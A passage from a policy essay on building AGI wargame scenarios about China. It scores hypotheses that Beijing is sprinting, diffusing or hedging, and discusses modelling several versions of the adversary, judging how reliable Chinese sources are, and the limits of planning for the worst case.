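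None of these experiments tested whether ACH reduces mirror-imaging. The British analysts also received all four hypotheses at the start, whereas a scenario writer's most serious mistake may be to leave one out. ACH might help with that by making the writer list alternatives, but these experiments don't show that it does. There is even less experimental evidence for the other two techniques. They take little effort and expose an argument to criticism, but using them shouldn't make a writer more confident in the answer.

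### Three hypotheses about Beijing

Suppose a writer in late 2026 is choosing between three hypotheses about Chinese policy: Beijing is sprinting to AGI, putting diffusion first, or hedging by spending mostly on diffusion while funding enough research to keep AGI within reach. The matrix scores each hypothesis against five pieces of evidence. A score of −1 means the evidence conflicts somewhat with the hypothesis, and −2 means it conflicts strongly.

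| Evidence | Sprint | Diffusion first | Hedge | Does it separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Plus plan for spreading AI through the economy | Fits | Fits | Fits | No |
| Limits on imports of Nvidia's H200 chips | −2 | Fits | Fits | Yes |
| Advanced chips left with many competing companies | −2 | Fits | Fits | Yes |
| State money for AGI research in Wuhan | Fits | −1 | Fits | Somewhat |
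| Half a sentence on AGI in the 2026 Five-Year Plan | −1 | −1 | Fits | Somewhat |
| Total | −5 | −2 | 0 | |

The fourth step removes the AI Plus plan from the evidence because it doesn't help distinguish between the hypotheses. A government sprinting to AGI would also want AI in its factories. The Five-Year Plan fits two of the hypotheses poorly, because a sprinting government would probably have written more about AGI, and one interested only in diffusion would have had no need to mention it.

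Hedging scores highest and sprinting lowest, but the sixth step shows how much this ranking depends on the two chip rows. Those rows would mean little if Beijing were running a secret programme on chips that outsiders hadn't counted. Without those rows, sprinting scores −1 and moves ahead of "diffusion first", which scores −2.

A method that counts only contrary evidence also favors vague hypotheses. The hypothesis that Beijing is hedging predicts a bit of everything, so almost no evidence can count against it. The writer should make it easier to disprove, for instance by specifying that a hedging Beijing would increase spending on AGI research every year and have a plan for pooling chips in an emergency.

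Assigning probabilities deals with some of these problems. For each hypothesis, the writer estimates how likely each piece of evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, multiplies the estimates, and then scales the results to add up to 100 percent. The two chip rows may both reflect a belief that AGI isn't near, so they should count as one piece of evidence. The Wuhan money and the Five-Year Plan can count as another. The figures here are invented, and the three hypotheses start out equally likely.

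| | Sprint | Diffusion first | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of this chip policy | 10% | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of this support for AGI research | 80% | 30% | 70% |
| Product | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Resulting probability | 12% | 26% | 62% |

Suppose another analyst thinks Beijing would hide a sprint well, and so puts the chance of seeing this chip policy during a sprint at 50 percent instead of 10. The probabilities become 40 percent for a sprint, 18 percent for diffusion first and 42 percent for hedging. The two analysts could agree about everything else in the matrix, so debating how many chips China could hide, and from whom, would be more useful than debating Xi's statements.

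### Writing several Beijings

An exercise built only on the most likely account of Beijing's thinking would still be risky. Paul Davis has spent three decades at RAND modelling adversaries, from Soviet leaders to Saddam Hussein and Kim Jong Il. His *Simple Culture-Informed Models of the Adversary* (2016) recommends having alternative models, because best estimates of an adversary's thinking have often been wrong. Planners who have more than one model are more likely to choose a strategy they can adapt.

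Three versions of Beijing are probably enough for an AGI scenario. Each should receive the same news of an American breakthrough, so that the players can see which Chinese responses depend on the news and which depend on Beijing's beliefs. The versions should also differ in more than aggression, because a Beijing that races, one that races faster and one that attacks could all rest on the same beliefs.

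Each version needs a page that lists its beliefs and their sources. An entry might read: "Beijing thinks it could catch up within a year. Source: remarks by Chinese technologists, including Tencent's chief AI scientist. No known statement by Xi. Low confidence." If the writer invented a belief to make the exercise work, the writer should say so there. Readers can then tell which beliefs are researched and which are invented, which is hard in most existing scenarios.

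China specialists should help write this page, because it will be too late to correct it once the exercise has begun. It would help to recruit two who disagree, such as one who thinks AGI is a national aim and one who thinks Beijing treats AI like electricity.

Chinese participants could catch mistakes that American specialists share. But a scholar from Beijing may not feel free to play a frightened or divided Politburo in front of foreigners, and might use the game to send Washington a message. It would be easier for the American team to draft mock Chinese policy papers and ask several Chinese scholars, separately, to mark what seems wrong. Chinese scholars working abroad might speak more freely, but they may know less about current Chinese politics.

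The China team should have several players with different interests. One could be the state security minister, who fears American cyberattacks, and others could represent the planning agency, the internet regulator and a company that wants to keep its chips. The player representing Xi would learn only what the others chose to tell him. The minister might exaggerate the American threat, and the company might promise to catch up in three months when its engineers had said nine. Xi could then make a bad decision for understandable reasons, which almost never happens in scenarios that treat Beijing as a single decision-maker.

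Finally, the writer should say in advance which observable signs would favour each version, so that later updates to the scenario rest on evidence rather than on opinion in Washington. Pooling the companies' chips or lifting the limits on H200s would suggest a sprint. The removal of AGI from research guidelines, together with the loss of funding for the Wuhan projects, would suggest diffusion first. Steadily growing AGI budgets, with the chips still scattered, would suggest hedging.

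### What if Chinese texts mislead?

A sceptic could object that this puts too much trust in documents the Party publishes for its own purposes. DIA tells analysts who use foreign-language sources to ask who translated a text, who published it, and what the author's purpose and biases are. It also complains that analysts too often treat deception as a separate question instead of considering it as they assess each source.

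These questions help distinguish more reliable Chinese texts from less reliable ones. Beijing risks little if Xi's speeches to foreign guests are insincere, but thousands of officials use a Five-Year Plan to decide what to spend money on, so a false one would mislead China's own government. Texts can also exaggerate Beijing's interest in AGI, for example when a local official relabels an ordinary computing project as an AGI project to get a subsidy.

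The writer can test this objection by removing both national plans from the matrix. Sprinting then scores −4, diffusion first −1 and hedging 0, so the order stays the same. The remaining evidence is mostly about chips and money. Outsiders still learn about those partly from Chinese announcements, but it is harder to fake a chip shortage in front of the companies that need the chips than to leave a sentence out of a plan.

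### Planning for the worst

A planner might accept all of this and still want to write only the scenario in which Beijing sprints toward AGI. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, argue that policymakers foresaw many of the forces behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab uprisings and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms they could take. They expect AI to be even more disruptive. If Beijing is sprinting and Washington has planned only for a China interested in using AI in factories, the mistake could do great harm.

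Officials should prepare for unlikely disasters, but they can prepare for a possibility without believing it. Officials who mistake a possibility for a fact can do great harm, as when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons stockpiles that turned out not to exist.

The difference matters most when a policy would be harmful if the worst case were false. Better security at American labs is useful against any of the three Beijings, as well as against criminals, so even a small chance of a sprint helps to justify it. But suppose, with invented numbers, that sabotaging Chinese data centres would benefit the United States by 50 if Beijing is sprinting and harm it by 40 if Beijing isn't. Sabotage is then worthwhile only if the chance of a sprint is above about 44 percent. In the earlier example, even the analyst who thought China was good at hiding a sprint put the chance at 40 percent,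 which is below that threshold.

The worst case is also not obvious. If Beijing is hedging and comes under attack, it might pool its chips and start the sprint that Washington feared, now with a grievance. A planner who considers only the case where Beijing is already sprinting will miss the risk that an attack could end its restraint.

A scenario can keep the sprint if its first page gives the writer's estimate of the sprint's likelihood, the conditions it needs and the strongest evidence against it. The organisers should also run a second session in which the players get the same American intelligence report of a Chinese crash programme, but the report is wrong. Any plan that players recommend in both sessions is probably a sound precaution. Before officials adopt a plan that works only if the report is true, they should find out how they would check such a report.
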